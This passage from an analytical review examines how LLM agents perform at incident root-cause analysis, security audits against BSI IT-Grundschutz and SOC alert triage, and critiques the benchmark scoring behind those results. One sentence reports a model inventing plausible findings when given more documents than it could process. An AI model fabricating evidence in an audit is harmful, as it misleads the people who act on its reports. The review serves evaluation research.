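| Leaves relevant components or measurements unexamined | 66 | 17 | 1,071 |
| Takes a prominent symptom for the cause | 34 | 21 | 669 |
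| Accepts a suspected cause or link without checking it | 71 | 27 | 311 |
| Reads silence or missing data as health | 46 | 15 | not counted |
| Keeps an early suspicion despite later evidence | 36 | 14 | not counted |

In Lu and colleagues' data, a typical misreading is to confuse the two ends of a call and blame the caller for a fault in the service it called. An agent that blames `cart` mistakes the symptom for the cause, and one that cleared `inventory` because it had no errors would be wrongly assuming that a service without errors is healthy.

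Kim and colleagues say many agents stop at the first anomaly instead of tracing it to its source. Failed runs can still be long. ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen averaged 51 rounds of queries when it failed and 43 when it succeeded. In the failed runs, it dropped the useful line of inquiry early, then searched elsewhere or repeated shallow queries.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without each kind of error to find out which matter most. It tested six open models, mostly small or old by current standards, and used GPT-5 to look for 16 kinds of error in 3,073 traces. Four kinds were associated with a drop of at least 15 points in the share of correct answers: fixing on one suspect too soon, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and not revising a claim that later evidence contradicts. The errors may not explain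 the whole drop, since hard cases may cause both the errors and the wrong answers. Another error, blaming the component that shows the symptom, was associated with more correct answers, because each run had to list three suspects and got credit if any of them was right.

Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design because the two most common errors were frequent with all five models. In RCA-Agent, one model plans the investigation without seeing the data, and a second writes the code and reports back in a summary. When the researchers also passed on the code and its full output, communication errors fell by up to 15 points. But all five models were tested on the same incidents, which could explain the similar error rates just as well. On RCAtlas, the same agent scored 32.2% with Luna and 63.3% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the design alone probably doesn't set the limit. Lu and colleagues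 have better evidence that design matters. They compared how often each error occurred in failed runs of six agents with two models. Error profiles were more alike for the same agent with different models (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is identical) than for different agents (0.77).

Prompting agents to avoid common errors has had mixed results. In two experiments, it got them to look in more places but didn't make them better at interpreting what they found. Kim and colleagues listed the errors in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, which mentioned them in its reasoning but misread the data as before. Lu and colleagues' add-on, DiagGuard, gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query and makes it check its draft answer against the evidence. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points across all fourteen combinations of agent, model and benchmark, but the share of runs that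 misread the data was 11.8% without DiagGuard and 13.6% with it.

A correct answer can also rest on a poor investigation. Lu and colleagues asked each agent to draw the path by which the fault had spread. Even in runs that named the right service, the average F1 for the links on that path never exceeded 0.67. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that found the right component and cause with incomplete evidence. An engineer who has to act on the diagnosis would want complete evidence, which a score for the first answer doesn't measure.

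### Letting the graph guide the search

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *GALA*. Their system, GALA+, gives the model little freedom. It first calculates two rankings of the suspects, one from metrics and one from call records, and a model merges them. For each suspect, a program then gathers the metrics, the error logs and the neighbours in the dependency graph. Models examine the top six suspects in parallel and rate their confidence that each is the cause. If the rating is at least 0.6, that branch of the search stops; otherwise it moves on to the suspect's neighbours, two at a time. A last model compares all the findings and writes the final ranking.

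GALA+ with GPT-4.1 mini ranked the correct pod first in 74.4% of 90 faults in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop, and 73.3% of 90 in TrainTicket, a larger ticket-booking system. Flow-of-Action scored about 48% on each. An agent free to choose its own next step scored 44.4% on Online Boutique and 24.4% on TrainTicket, and Tian and colleagues found that it often drifted away from plausible candidates. On RCAtlas, however, the agents with the most freedom to choose their steps scored highest.

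The free agent that GALA+ beat in Tian and colleagues' study chose from a fixed menu of actions, such as visiting a neighbour or querying a log. Unlike Codex, which Bi and colleagues tested, it could not write its own analysis code. Neither study tested both GALA+ and a general coding agent, so nobody has compared the two on the same cases.

Weaker models may also need more guidance. GPT-4.1 mini is well behind the models in RCAtlas, and Bi and colleagues say they can't tell whether their ranking holds for such models. Riddell and colleagues' results suggest it might not. When two of their smallest models had to write a plan and follow it, 77% and 87% of the runs hit execution errors, such as running out of steps. A program that manages the investigation does that work for a weak model, while a strong model can do it without help.

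GALA+ also presents each suspect's metrics, error logs and neighbours together, unlike a procedure that skips the logs. In the cart case, the file on `cart` would contain the refused connections and list `inventory` as a neighbour, which is more than was given to Flow-of-Action's model. GALA+ could still fail if the model rated `cart` at 0.6, because that would end the branch before it reached `inventory`.

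Much of GALA+'s accuracy comes from the calculations that precede the search. Without the ranking from call records, its score fell from 74.4% to 35.6% on Online Boutique, but only to 68.9% on TrainTicket. The best method without a language model scored 66.7% on each system, about 7 or 8 points below GALA+. The faults in Online Boutique hit only five services, which makes a good shortlist easier to produce. GALA+ included the right answer in its top three in 99% of cases on Online Boutique, 86% on TrainTicket and 62% on a third benchmark, which has 25 types of fault.

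The two results are compatible if guidance helps when it gives the model more evidence and hurts when it keeps the model from seeing evidence. This explanation also fits Gopal and Krishnan's experiment, where the rules about faults helped but the fixed order of work did not.

### Faulty cases in the older benchmarks

Before they ran anything, Bi and colleagues screened 542 of the 2,359 cases in their source datasets, and only 348 passed. Some failed for more than one reason:

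| Reason for exclusion | Cases |
|---|---|
| Trouble already present before the fault, or another fault close by | 69 |
| No evidence of the fault in the records | 56 |
| Incomplete data | 38 |
| Fault starts too late in the incident period | 37 |
| Several faults where there should be one | 20 |
| Culprit or its data missing | 14 |
| Contradictory labels | 8 |

Five more cases failed a preliminary check for multiple faults. If the "normal" period already contains problems, an agent that compares before and after gets a misleading baseline. If the fault left no evidence, an agent can only get the right answer by luck. Because more than a third of the screened cases failed, low scores on unscreened benchmarks are weaker evidence about agents than they seem. Kim and colleagues' 12.5% comes from the full OpenRCA set, and answers also had to give the right time and reason. On the 14 OpenRCA cases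 in RCAtlas, where naming the component is enough, Codex averaged 65.5%. Riddell and colleagues did screen one of their two datasets, and removing faults that overlapped or fell in gaps in the data cut it from 16,205 faults to 4,343.

High scores can be misleading too. One of the source datasets, RCAEval, puts its faults in only five services per system, so anyone who notices this can guess right 20% of the time. Other benchmarks compare the wording of a diagnosis with the reference answer. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer. One model's diagnosis was a vague "backend service, API, or database" problem, but it still scored well because it repeated the symptom and stock phrases about the incident.

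Screening may have biased RCAtlas towards faults that language models can detect, because a case could stay in if either an automatic check or Claude Sonnet 5.5 found evidence of the fault. Real incidents are not screened, and they sometimes have missing records or two faults at once, so an agent that gets 87% on RCAtlas would probably do worse on them.

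## A security audit compared with an expert's

In a security audit, an auditor reads an organisation's records and judges what it owns, how much protection each asset needs and whether the required safeguards are in place. Unlike a replayed failure, an audit has no planted fault to check an answer against. The closest substitute is another expert's audit of the same organisation, which companies seldom publish.

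Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published a worked example of its audit method, IT-Grundschutz, in which experts have filled in every stage for a fictitious manufacturer called RecPlast. The company has 134 assets (computers, applications, rooms, business processes and so on), 881 dependencies between them, and 3,497 security requirements. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) had agents audit RecPlast and scored them against the BSI's answers. Few tests come closer to an auditor's real work, because the agents had to go through several stages of an audit.

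The five models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. All are small or old, and far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Muth and Margraf wanted a system that smaller companies could afford, since the EU's NIS-2 directive now requires thousands of them to manage their security risks to a recognised standard. GPT-4.1 first converted RecPlast's documents into a graph database for the agents to search, so anything lost in the conversion was probably hard for all five models to find. The researchers scored each stage separately so that mistakes in one stage would not carry over into the next.

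### How protection needs pass along dependencies

IT-Grundschutz rates every asset as normal, high or very high on three counts: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered the data) and availability. The auditor starts with the business processes, because the damage to a process is something people can estimate, such as the harm if salary records leaked. A server matters only because of what runs on it, so it inherits its rating by the maximum rule:

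need of an asset = the highest of its own need and the needs of all assets that rely on it

Take three invented assets. The process `payroll` relies on the application `hr-app`, which relies on the server `srv-3`. Here are their confidentiality ratings, with and without the second link:

| Asset | Own need | Both links recorded | Link from `hr-app` to `srv-3` missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payroll` | very high | very high | very high |
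| `hr-app` | normal | very high | very high |
| `srv-3` | normal | very high | normal |

If the agent overlooks that link, nothing seems to rely on `srv-3`, so the server that holds the salary records gets ordinary protection. The mistake isn't visible in the finished table. If the agent instead invents a link, such as by assuming that `hr-app` also uses the print server, the print server is rated "very high" too, and the company needlessly pays to protect it.

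Two other rules adjust the result. Many minor services on one machine can raise its rating, because they would all fail together. An asset can get a lower rating if it handles only the harmless part of a critical process, as a server does when it stores encrypted data without the keys. In Muth and Margraf's system, a model rates only the business processes, and ordinary code applies the rules.

### Missing assets and invented links

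The agents found between 44% and 57% of RecPlast's assets, and gpt-oss-120b had the best F1, at 52.3%. They also listed many assets that the BSI's inventory lacks, though Muth and Margraf could trace all of these to the company documents. An auditor they interviewed welcomed the extras, because real inventories often omit things like internet-connected vacuum cleaners. The missing assets are more serious, because an asset that is absent from the inventory gets no rating and no safeguards. Even Claude Haiku, which found the most, missed more than four in ten, so Muth and Margraf are generous in calling this recall high.

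Claude Haiku also had the best F1 on dependencies, at 53.8%. Muth and Margraf report that the models often added dependencies that are typical of such systems but absent from RecPlast's documents, for example by assuming that a web server always connects to a certain type of database. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model asked to find planted absurdities in more documents than it could process made up plausible ones of its own.

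As described, the system's safeguard against invented links can't catch a false link between two real components, which is the kind of error that guessing from typical systems produces. The agent proposes a link based on a component's description, then looks up the target in the graph database, and the system confirms the link if the target exists. This does catch links to servers that RecPlast doesn't own.

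Muth and Margraf did not count invented links separately, so it is hard to say how often the models guessed. The upper limit is the share of proposed links that match no pair of components in the reference, which was 5% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4o mini also proposed far fewer links, 455 against 1,559.

### Half credit for half-right links

The published dependency scores are higher than the paper's own rule allows. Muth and Margraf write that they accepted only exact matches, with the right two components and the right type of link. GPT-5 mini had 251 exact matches. Another 581 of its proposals were partial matches, which had the right components but the wrong type. Exact matches alone would give it a precision of 251 / 1,559 = 16.1% and a recall of 251 / 881 = 28.5%. The published figures are 34.7% and 61.5%, and half credit for partial matches reproduces both:

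(251 + 0.5 × 581) / 1,559 = 34.7%

(251 + 0.5 × 581) / 881 = 61.5%

Muth and Margraf give this split only for GPT-5 mini. If they scored the other models in the same way, it is possible to work back from the published totals to the exact matches:

| Model | Links proposed | Right components | Published F1 | F1 for exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,416 | 854 | 53.8% | about 33% |
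| GPT-4.1 | 1,578 | 857 | 49.0% | about 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 455 | 433 | 47.1% | about 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,559 | 832 | 44.4% | 20.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 614 | 485 | 42.5% | about 20% |

Claude Haiku stays first either way, but the best score drops by about 20 points.

Which score is fairer depends on the kinds of partial match, which Muth and Margraf don't report. The reference has 345 links of the type "required" and 345 of the type "required for", and its other types also come in opposite pairs of nearly equal size. It therefore seems to record most links twice, once from each end, and some partial matches may be links that the model reversed. A reversed link would pass the protection need in the wrong direction, so it deserves no credit. Writing "requires" where the reference has "located in" may do little harm, since a room inherits needs from the machines inside it. Ignoring the type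 would raise GPT-5 mini's recall to as much as 94%.

Some of the asset scores are also slightly off. For example, GPT-4.1's 68 correct assets out of 174 come to 39.1%, but the paper gives 40.7%.

### One rating for nearly everything

For protection needs, the paper gives the percentage of assets each model rated correctly, grouped by the BSI's rating. The number of assets in each group is in brackets.

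| BSI's rating | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: normal (13) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidentiality: high (102) | 6.1 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Confidentiality: very high (18) | 88.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Integrity: normal (35) | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrity: high (94) | 3.8 | 93.7 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
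| Integrity: very high (4) | 100 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Availability: normal (60) | 0 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Availability: high (34) | 0 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Availability: very high (39) | 97.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini downgraded most of the assets that need very high confidentiality to "high", and all five models overrated almost every asset that the BSI considers normal. These errors have a common source. A system that gives every asset the same middle rating will underrate the critical ones and overrate the ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 rated nearly everything "high" on confidentiality and integrity, and nearly everything "very high" on availability. Its 95.1% on the second row is weak evidence of good judgement, because a program that always answered "high" would get 100% there.

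GPT-4o mini tended to rate assets "very high". Only 4 of its ratings were too low, against 23 for GPT-4.1, but it identified hardly any of the "high" assets. The auditor whom Muth and Margraf interviewed said that people also choose the higher rating when in doubt. That is sensible for a few doubtful cases, but if every asset is rated this way, the company can't use the ratings to decide where to spend its money.

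The code may partly explain the missing "normal" ratings. Under the maximum rule, one overrated process raises the rating of everything it relies on. The system then keeps the highest result from all its rules. Taken literally, this means the rule for assets that handle only harmless data has no effect, because it can only lower a rating. Muth and Margraf instead attribute the missing ratings to a lack of organisation-specific context in the models' training data. Separate scores for the 18 business processes would help to show which explanation is right, because only those ratings come directly from a model, but the paper doesn't report them.

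Claude Haiku and gpt-oss-120b have identical values in all nine rows. Muth and Margraf mention the match without explaining it. The two models may have rated the processes alike, in which case the code would have given them the same ratings for everything else, or the match could be a copying error. The groups at the highest ratings are also very small. Only four assets are at "very high" for integrity, so GPT-5 mini's 25% is a single asset.

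After the ratings, an agent matches each asset to the BSI's modules, which are standard lists of threats and requirements for things like "general server" or "laptop". If the agent misses a module, the rest of the audit can leave out hundreds of requirements. Claude Haiku did best. It found 102 of the 137 correct assignments but also made 162 wrong ones, for an F1 of 50.9%. Some of the wrong assignments result from the agent's design, because it looked up three modules per asset and the reference averages 1.6. GPT-4.1 assigned modules to only 16 of the 84 assets that should have had them.

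### Judging whether requirements are met

The last stage that Muth and Margraf tested is the check itself. For each requirement, the agent retrieves passages from the company's documents, decides whether RecPlast meets the requirement, and cites its evidence. The best accuracy was 32%, from GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini got 21% and gpt-oss-120b 19%. The verdicts break down as follows (the paper omits GPT-5 mini here):

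| Verdict | BSI | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 2,854 | 1,212 | 1,125 | 1,247 | 249 |
| Partly met | 166 | 389 | 354 | 384 | 709 |
| Not met | 97 | 1,634 | 1,477 | 1,457 | 2,143 |
| Dispensable | 380 | 262 | 541 | 409 | 396 |

RecPlast is a well-run company, so an agent that always answered "met" would be right in 81.6% of cases. The models instead reported thousands of failures. The BSI gave only 97 "not met" verdicts, so at least 1,537 of GPT-4.1's 1,634 must be wrong. Such false alarms create extra work for a company, whereas an agent that closes security alerts can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack.

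If GPT-4.1's verdicts were shuffled at random among the requirements, about 31% would still be correct, so its 32% accuracy is little evidence that it could tell one requirement from another. The same calculation gives about 30% for GPT-4o mini and 32% for gpt-oss-120b, well above their actual scores. Scoring that far below chance over 3,497 requirements is odd, and a fault in the scoring or an unusual definition of accuracy could explain it as well as poor reading.

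### Mention and proof

Muth and Margraf conclude that the models "cannot distinguish mentioning a security concept from proving its implementation". For example, if a company must test its backups, a policy that reads "the IT department restores a backup every quarter" mentions the safeguard, while a dated record of last quarter's restore is evidence that the company did it. Official audits distinguish between the two. *Automating the RMF* (2025) explains that under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, a provider describes its safeguards in a security plan that often exceeds 800 pages, and an independent assessor then audits whether they are in place.

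The distinction is important but doesn't explain RecPlast's results very well. A model that mistook a mention for proof would return "met" too often, but these models returned it far too rarely. It seems more likely that the agents didn't find the evidence, or that RecPlast's documents don't contain enough of it. The BSI's experts could simply decide that their imaginary company tests its backups. Muth and Margraf don't report whether a human auditor who saw only those documents would agree with the 2,854 "met" verdicts.

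This may also be why the models claimed too much about dependencies and too little about requirements. In both stages they had to deal with gaps in the documents. When asked what a web server relies on, a model can fill the gap with a typical answer from general knowledge of IT. But if it has to cite evidence that the company has met a requirement and finds none, the natural answer is "no". Nobody has tested this explanation, but a fair test would be easy. It would involve removing the passages about a known dependency and a known safeguard, then checking how the agent responds to each gap.

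In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) tested whether the written policies of two real organisations cover 1,007 security controls from an American standard fully, partly or not at all. Documents can answer that question, and the paper makes no claim about whether anyone follows the policies. (Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) limit "conformity" in the same way in *ReCon*, a test of small models on security policies.) Two security researchers labelled every control independently, then settled their disagreements. Before they settled them, their agreement was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

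Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reached an F1 of 88.5% for the first organisation and 82.3% for the second. GPT-4o mini, which scored 21% on RecPlast's requirements, had an accuracy of 77% and 76% here. The label sets and documents differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4o mini's higher scores here show that weak models alone can't explain the RecPlast result. The people who wrote Saha and Shukla's reference answers judged what the policies say, as the model had to.

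The procedure mattered about as much as the model. When the model had to judge coverage, list the gaps and recommend changes in one reply, F1 was only about 65% for both organisations. When it judged coverage first and dealt with gaps afterwards, F1 rose by 24 points for one organisation and 17 for the other. Saha and Shukla think that asking for everything in one reply lets a model treat a relevant passage as sufficient. For example, a policy may require regular reviews of user accounts without saying who does them or how often. Most of the stronger models' remaining errors involved such partly covered controls.

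Mitchell and Wang (2026) suggest a more detailed record in *Agentic Interpretation*, an as yet untested proposal for analysing programs. For each claim, the agent rates the evidence for and the evidence against separately, each as absent, weak or strong. For the backup requirement, the policy sentence would be weak evidence for, and a record of a failed restore would be strong evidence against. If the documents never mention backups, that counts as only weak evidence against, since the company may test them without writing it down. An auditor could then ask for records in the weak cases. If the agent just answered "no", someone would be sent to fix a problem that may not exist.

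Requiring an agent to cite evidence in a fixed, checkable form also helps, although a citation can lead to a real record without supporting the agent's claim. In *EAIR* (2026), where a model audits other agents, 98.8% of its citations led to a real record under such rules, compared with 48.3% without them.

### Compliance audits with stronger models

No one has published a rerun of the RecPlast audit with a leading model. The nearest comparison is *TrustBench* (Gurnaney, 2026), which gave newer models invented evidence for SOC 2, a common security audit for service companies. Each of the 20 tasks contains up to eight documents, such as policies, system settings, access logs and lists of departed staff, with planted gaps for the model to find. Most tasks also include irrelevant documents or apparent gaps that a recorded exception excuses. *TrustBench* also tested two of the models used in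 the RecPlast audit.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Findings per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 47% | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 63% | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 39% | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 50% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 48% | 6.8 |

The stronger models found most of the planted gaps, but on average only about half of the gaps they reported matched ones that had been planted. So false alarms remain common even where the evidence includes logs and settings as well as policies. The precision figures are probably too low, because the grading program looks for keywords and counts every unplanned finding as wrong. Some of Opus's extra findings were reasonable, such as an emergency change approved in a private chat message with no audit trail.

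In TrustBench's larger, 153-task version, GPT-4.1 averaged 57% and Sonnet 4.6, the best of the six models, averaged 70%, a modest gain for a much newer model. The results for individual tasks contradict Gurnaney's conclusion that no model exceeds 28% on tasks that require judging whether a gap matters. GPT-5.5 scored 57% and Sonnet 55% on one of the hardest of these tasks, and several models scored above 80% on others. The benchmark is one person's work, and in the 20-task study each model had only one try at each task, so small differences between models mean little.

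*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite bias, toward leniency, in some models' legal assessments. Ten models and a team of legal experts rated how likely 120 fictional AI systems were to comply with the EU's AI Act. Three experts rated each system, from a document written as its provider might write it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the experts' median rating, but the smaller o3 mini rated compliance higher than the median in 54.2% of cases and lower in 1.7%. A weak model may be too ready to accept a provider's favourable account of its own system. A prompt that demanded harsh criticism made GPT-4o less lenient but reduced its overall agreement with the experts. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, and gave one credit-scoring system ratings of 1, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale.

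Models do best when someone else has established the facts and written down the rules. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) supplied both for 300 invented company projects, each of which had to pass a series of reviews by departments such as legal, security and procurement. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 95% of individual reviews correctly and GPT-5.6 Luna 83%. They got every review right for 77% and 42% of projects, respectively. A simple rule-following program completed all 1,700 reviews correctly. Such a program would also apply the maximum rule to `srv-3` correctly, but it would still rate the server "normal" if its data lacked the link to `hr-app`.

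## Investigating security alerts and dismissing real attacks

When the models in the RecPlast audit found no evidence of a safeguard, they mostly reported it missing, which produced false alarms. Agents that investigate security alerts can make the opposite mistake. When they search the logs and find nothing, they may conclude that nothing happened and miss an attack.

Larger companies run a security operations centre, where analysts review alerts from automatic detection rules. A rule may fire on every failed web request or every login of a certain type, so most alerts have a harmless cause. The analyst who first sees an alert either escalates it for deeper analysis or dismisses it. An unnecessary escalation wastes a colleague's time, but a wrong dismissal can be much worse because nobody may look at the alert again.

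In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark for the first decision about an alert, whether to escalate or dismiss it. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through Wazuh, a searchable log system with its own detection rules. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. An agent receives one alert and has to find everything else itself. It can search for other alerts by rule, machine and time, look up records that mention a user or an address, and count events over a period. It then gives its decision and a reason.

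### Five ways to organise one model's reasoning

The main comparison used GPT-4.1 throughout, with the same tools, and varied only how the model went about the investigation.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three tool calls, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) | 0.744 |
| ReAct | Up to five calls, each chosen after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 0.625 |
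| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct runs and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 0.62 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own answer, revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 0.550 |
| CoVe | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, revises | 158 (70.2%) | 0.371 |

(The paper gives the counts for ReAct and Self-Refine only indirectly, through other totals.)

Extra reasoning did not help. CoVe used more than six times as many tokens per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed the most attacks. Direct-Prompt's scores imply that it raised only one false alarm among 1,022 harmless alerts, so it dismissed alerts much too readily.

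The five approaches often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one approach. GPT-4.1 could therefore recognise most of the attacks, but whether it did depended on how the investigation went. Each approach ran only once per alert, so chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

### When an empty search means something

When none of its searches returned any records, ReAct dismissed 69 of 70 attack alerts (98.6%). When at least one search returned records, it dismissed 47 of 155 (30.3%). Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% of attack alerts after finding nothing and 27.6% otherwise.

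Whether it is reasonable to be reassured by an empty search depends on how likely the search was to find something if the attack was real. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of an attack after an empty search = odds before × P(empty if attack) / P(empty if harmless)

Suppose an analyst suspects that someone has guessed a password, and puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 4. Guessing nearly always leaves failed logins behind, so if the log is complete, a search for them might come back empty 2% of the time after an attack and 80% of the time after an ordinary login. (These figures are invented.) An empty result then lowers the odds to 1 to 160, which is good evidence that there was no attack. Now suppose the alert is about a request for an odd web address, and the agent searches for other requests for exactly that address. A scanning program tries each address once, so the search will find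 nothing whether or not there is an attack. Because an empty result is about equally likely in both cases, the odds stay at about 1 to 4.

ALERT-BENCH seems to have been closer to the second case. In the published counts over all five approaches, roughly a fifth of investigations retrieved no records, both for attack alerts and for harmless ones. Retrieving no records was therefore almost no evidence of whether an alert was real, but agents dismissed alerts far more often when it happened.

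Tsegai and colleagues cite the harmless alerts as a control, because the dismissal rate for those alerts changed by at most 2.8 points depending on whether the searches returned anything. This control is limited because the agents dismissed more than 90% of harmless alerts anyway, so the rate had little room to rise. Some attack alerts may also be both hard to judge and likely to produce empty searches, for example because they involve an isolated event with no related activity. Comparing two approaches on the same alerts is more useful. Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers (85 and 79) of the 120 attack alerts for which both retrieved records. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches came back empty more often.

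Still, the agent had retrieved records in 391 of the 602 wrong dismissals across the five approaches, so empty searches don't explain most of the failures. The other 211 dismissals followed an investigation that found nothing.

An empty result is evidence that an event didn't happen only if the logs would have recorded the event, the query would have matched it, and the query actually ran. An agent can check much of this with a second search for something that should be there. Suppose a search for a user's failed logins returns nothing. If a search for all of that user's logins returns seven, the log evidently covers the user. If a search for the machine that raised the alert returns nothing, the agent has probably used the wrong name or time range. ALERT-BENCH returns an error message when a query fails, but many tools don't, and *Search Engines Never Say No* cites earlier work in which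 agents treated an empty reply from a broken tool as data.

An agent also shouldn't search forever. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents had to answer questions with a search tool that had stopped working. Even after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Besides searching again or dismissing an alert, an agent that triages alerts needs the option to escalate it and state what it could not find.

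### Second thoughts without new evidence

Self-Refine and CoVe both let the model reconsider its decision, and both made it worse:

| Approach | Wrong decisions repaired | Right decisions broken | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 0.665 | 0.550 |
| CoVe | 25 | 132 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe mostly withdrew correct escalations, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved no new records since its first answer, so it was changing its verdict on the same incomplete evidence.

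Reconsidering an answer can work when something outside the model shows that the answer is wrong. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), agents answered questions about simulated attacks by querying a database of security logs. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.273 with one try to 0.505 with up to three tries and a chance to reflect after each failure. Retrying without reflection gave 0.473, so most of the gain came from the extra tries. But the benchmark told the agent when it had failed, which nobody can do for a live alert.

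The five approaches in ALERT-BENCH also dismissed alerts on no more evidence than they needed to escalate them. They made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation. Four of the five had fewer successful searches before dismissing (for ReAct, 0.92 on average against 1.24). Most dismissed alerts were harmless, and a short check may be enough for many of them. But an agent can't identify those in advance, and none of the five designs required a fuller investigation before closing an alert.

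### AIDA and the higher standard for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues' remedy, AIDA, divides the work among three roles, each a separate call to the model:

- The Strategist searches the logs, with up to five tool calls per round, and then has to commit to a conclusion and cite its evidence.
- The Adversary sees that conclusion and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing information.
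- The Judge reads both sides and either decides or orders another round, up to a limit of three.

An ordinary program runs the searches and records empty results separately from failed queries. By design, the Judge applies unequal standards of proof. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, but can dismiss one based on either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it.

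One alert concerned a successful login to a mail server from inside the company. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, inferred that a script had made them, and called the alert an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that the records showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. The absence of failed logins was evidence against an attack here because the search had returned the account's other logins.

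On the full sample, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.958. It made an average of 4.79 tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five other approaches. The higher rate added little unnecessary work, because a perfect agent would have escalated the 18.0% of alerts that were attacks. The computing cost is more noticeable, at about 11 cents an alert, or roughly 1,100 dollars a day for a centre with 10,000 daily alerts.

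The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time. But in all 31 cases the Strategist had wanted to escalate a harmless alert. The Judge never rescued an attack that the Strategist had dismissed, so the fall in misses must have come from the Strategist. The ablations, in which Tsegai and colleagues removed roles on a subset of 300 alerts, fit this:

| Version | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
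|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth as many tokens. The only difference too large to attribute to chance is between full AIDA and the version without a Judge, and it comes from false alarms. A company most worried about missing attacks might even prefer to leave out the Adversary, although a difference of two alerts is weak evidence.

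So most of the improvement over Direct-Prompt came before any challenge. The Strategist's instructions are a likely reason. They tell the model that missing an attack is far worse than escalating needlessly, and that a lack of related events in searches "is not evidence the alert is benign". They add that for scanning and other single-step events, the alert's content is often the only sign of an attack, and that the model should escalate when the alert itself contains signs of an attacker's tools, even if the searches add little. Tsegai and colleagues don't report a run in which Direct-Prompt gets the same instructions, which would have tested this explanation directly. The Strategist also has a larger search budget and tidier search results, which may have helped.

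### Two rules that give away the answer

The attack alerts in the sample are very uniform. Wazuh's rule for a web-server error fired on 187 of them, and its rule for repeated errors from one source fired on another 33. Neither rule fired on a single harmless alert. A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed the rest would have

recall = 220 / 225 = 97.8%

precision = 220 / 220 = 100%

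and an F1 of 0.989, which is better than AIDA's, with no language model at all.

Such a program would be unreliable elsewhere, because broken links and mistyped addresses cause the same errors on any busy website. The benchmark cannot distinguish an agent that weighs evidence from one that merely treats web errors as signs of an attack. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so the emphasis on scanning may suit this sample particularly well. Apart from the two kinds of web scan, the sample has five attack alerts, of which AIDA and Direct-Prompt each escalated one.

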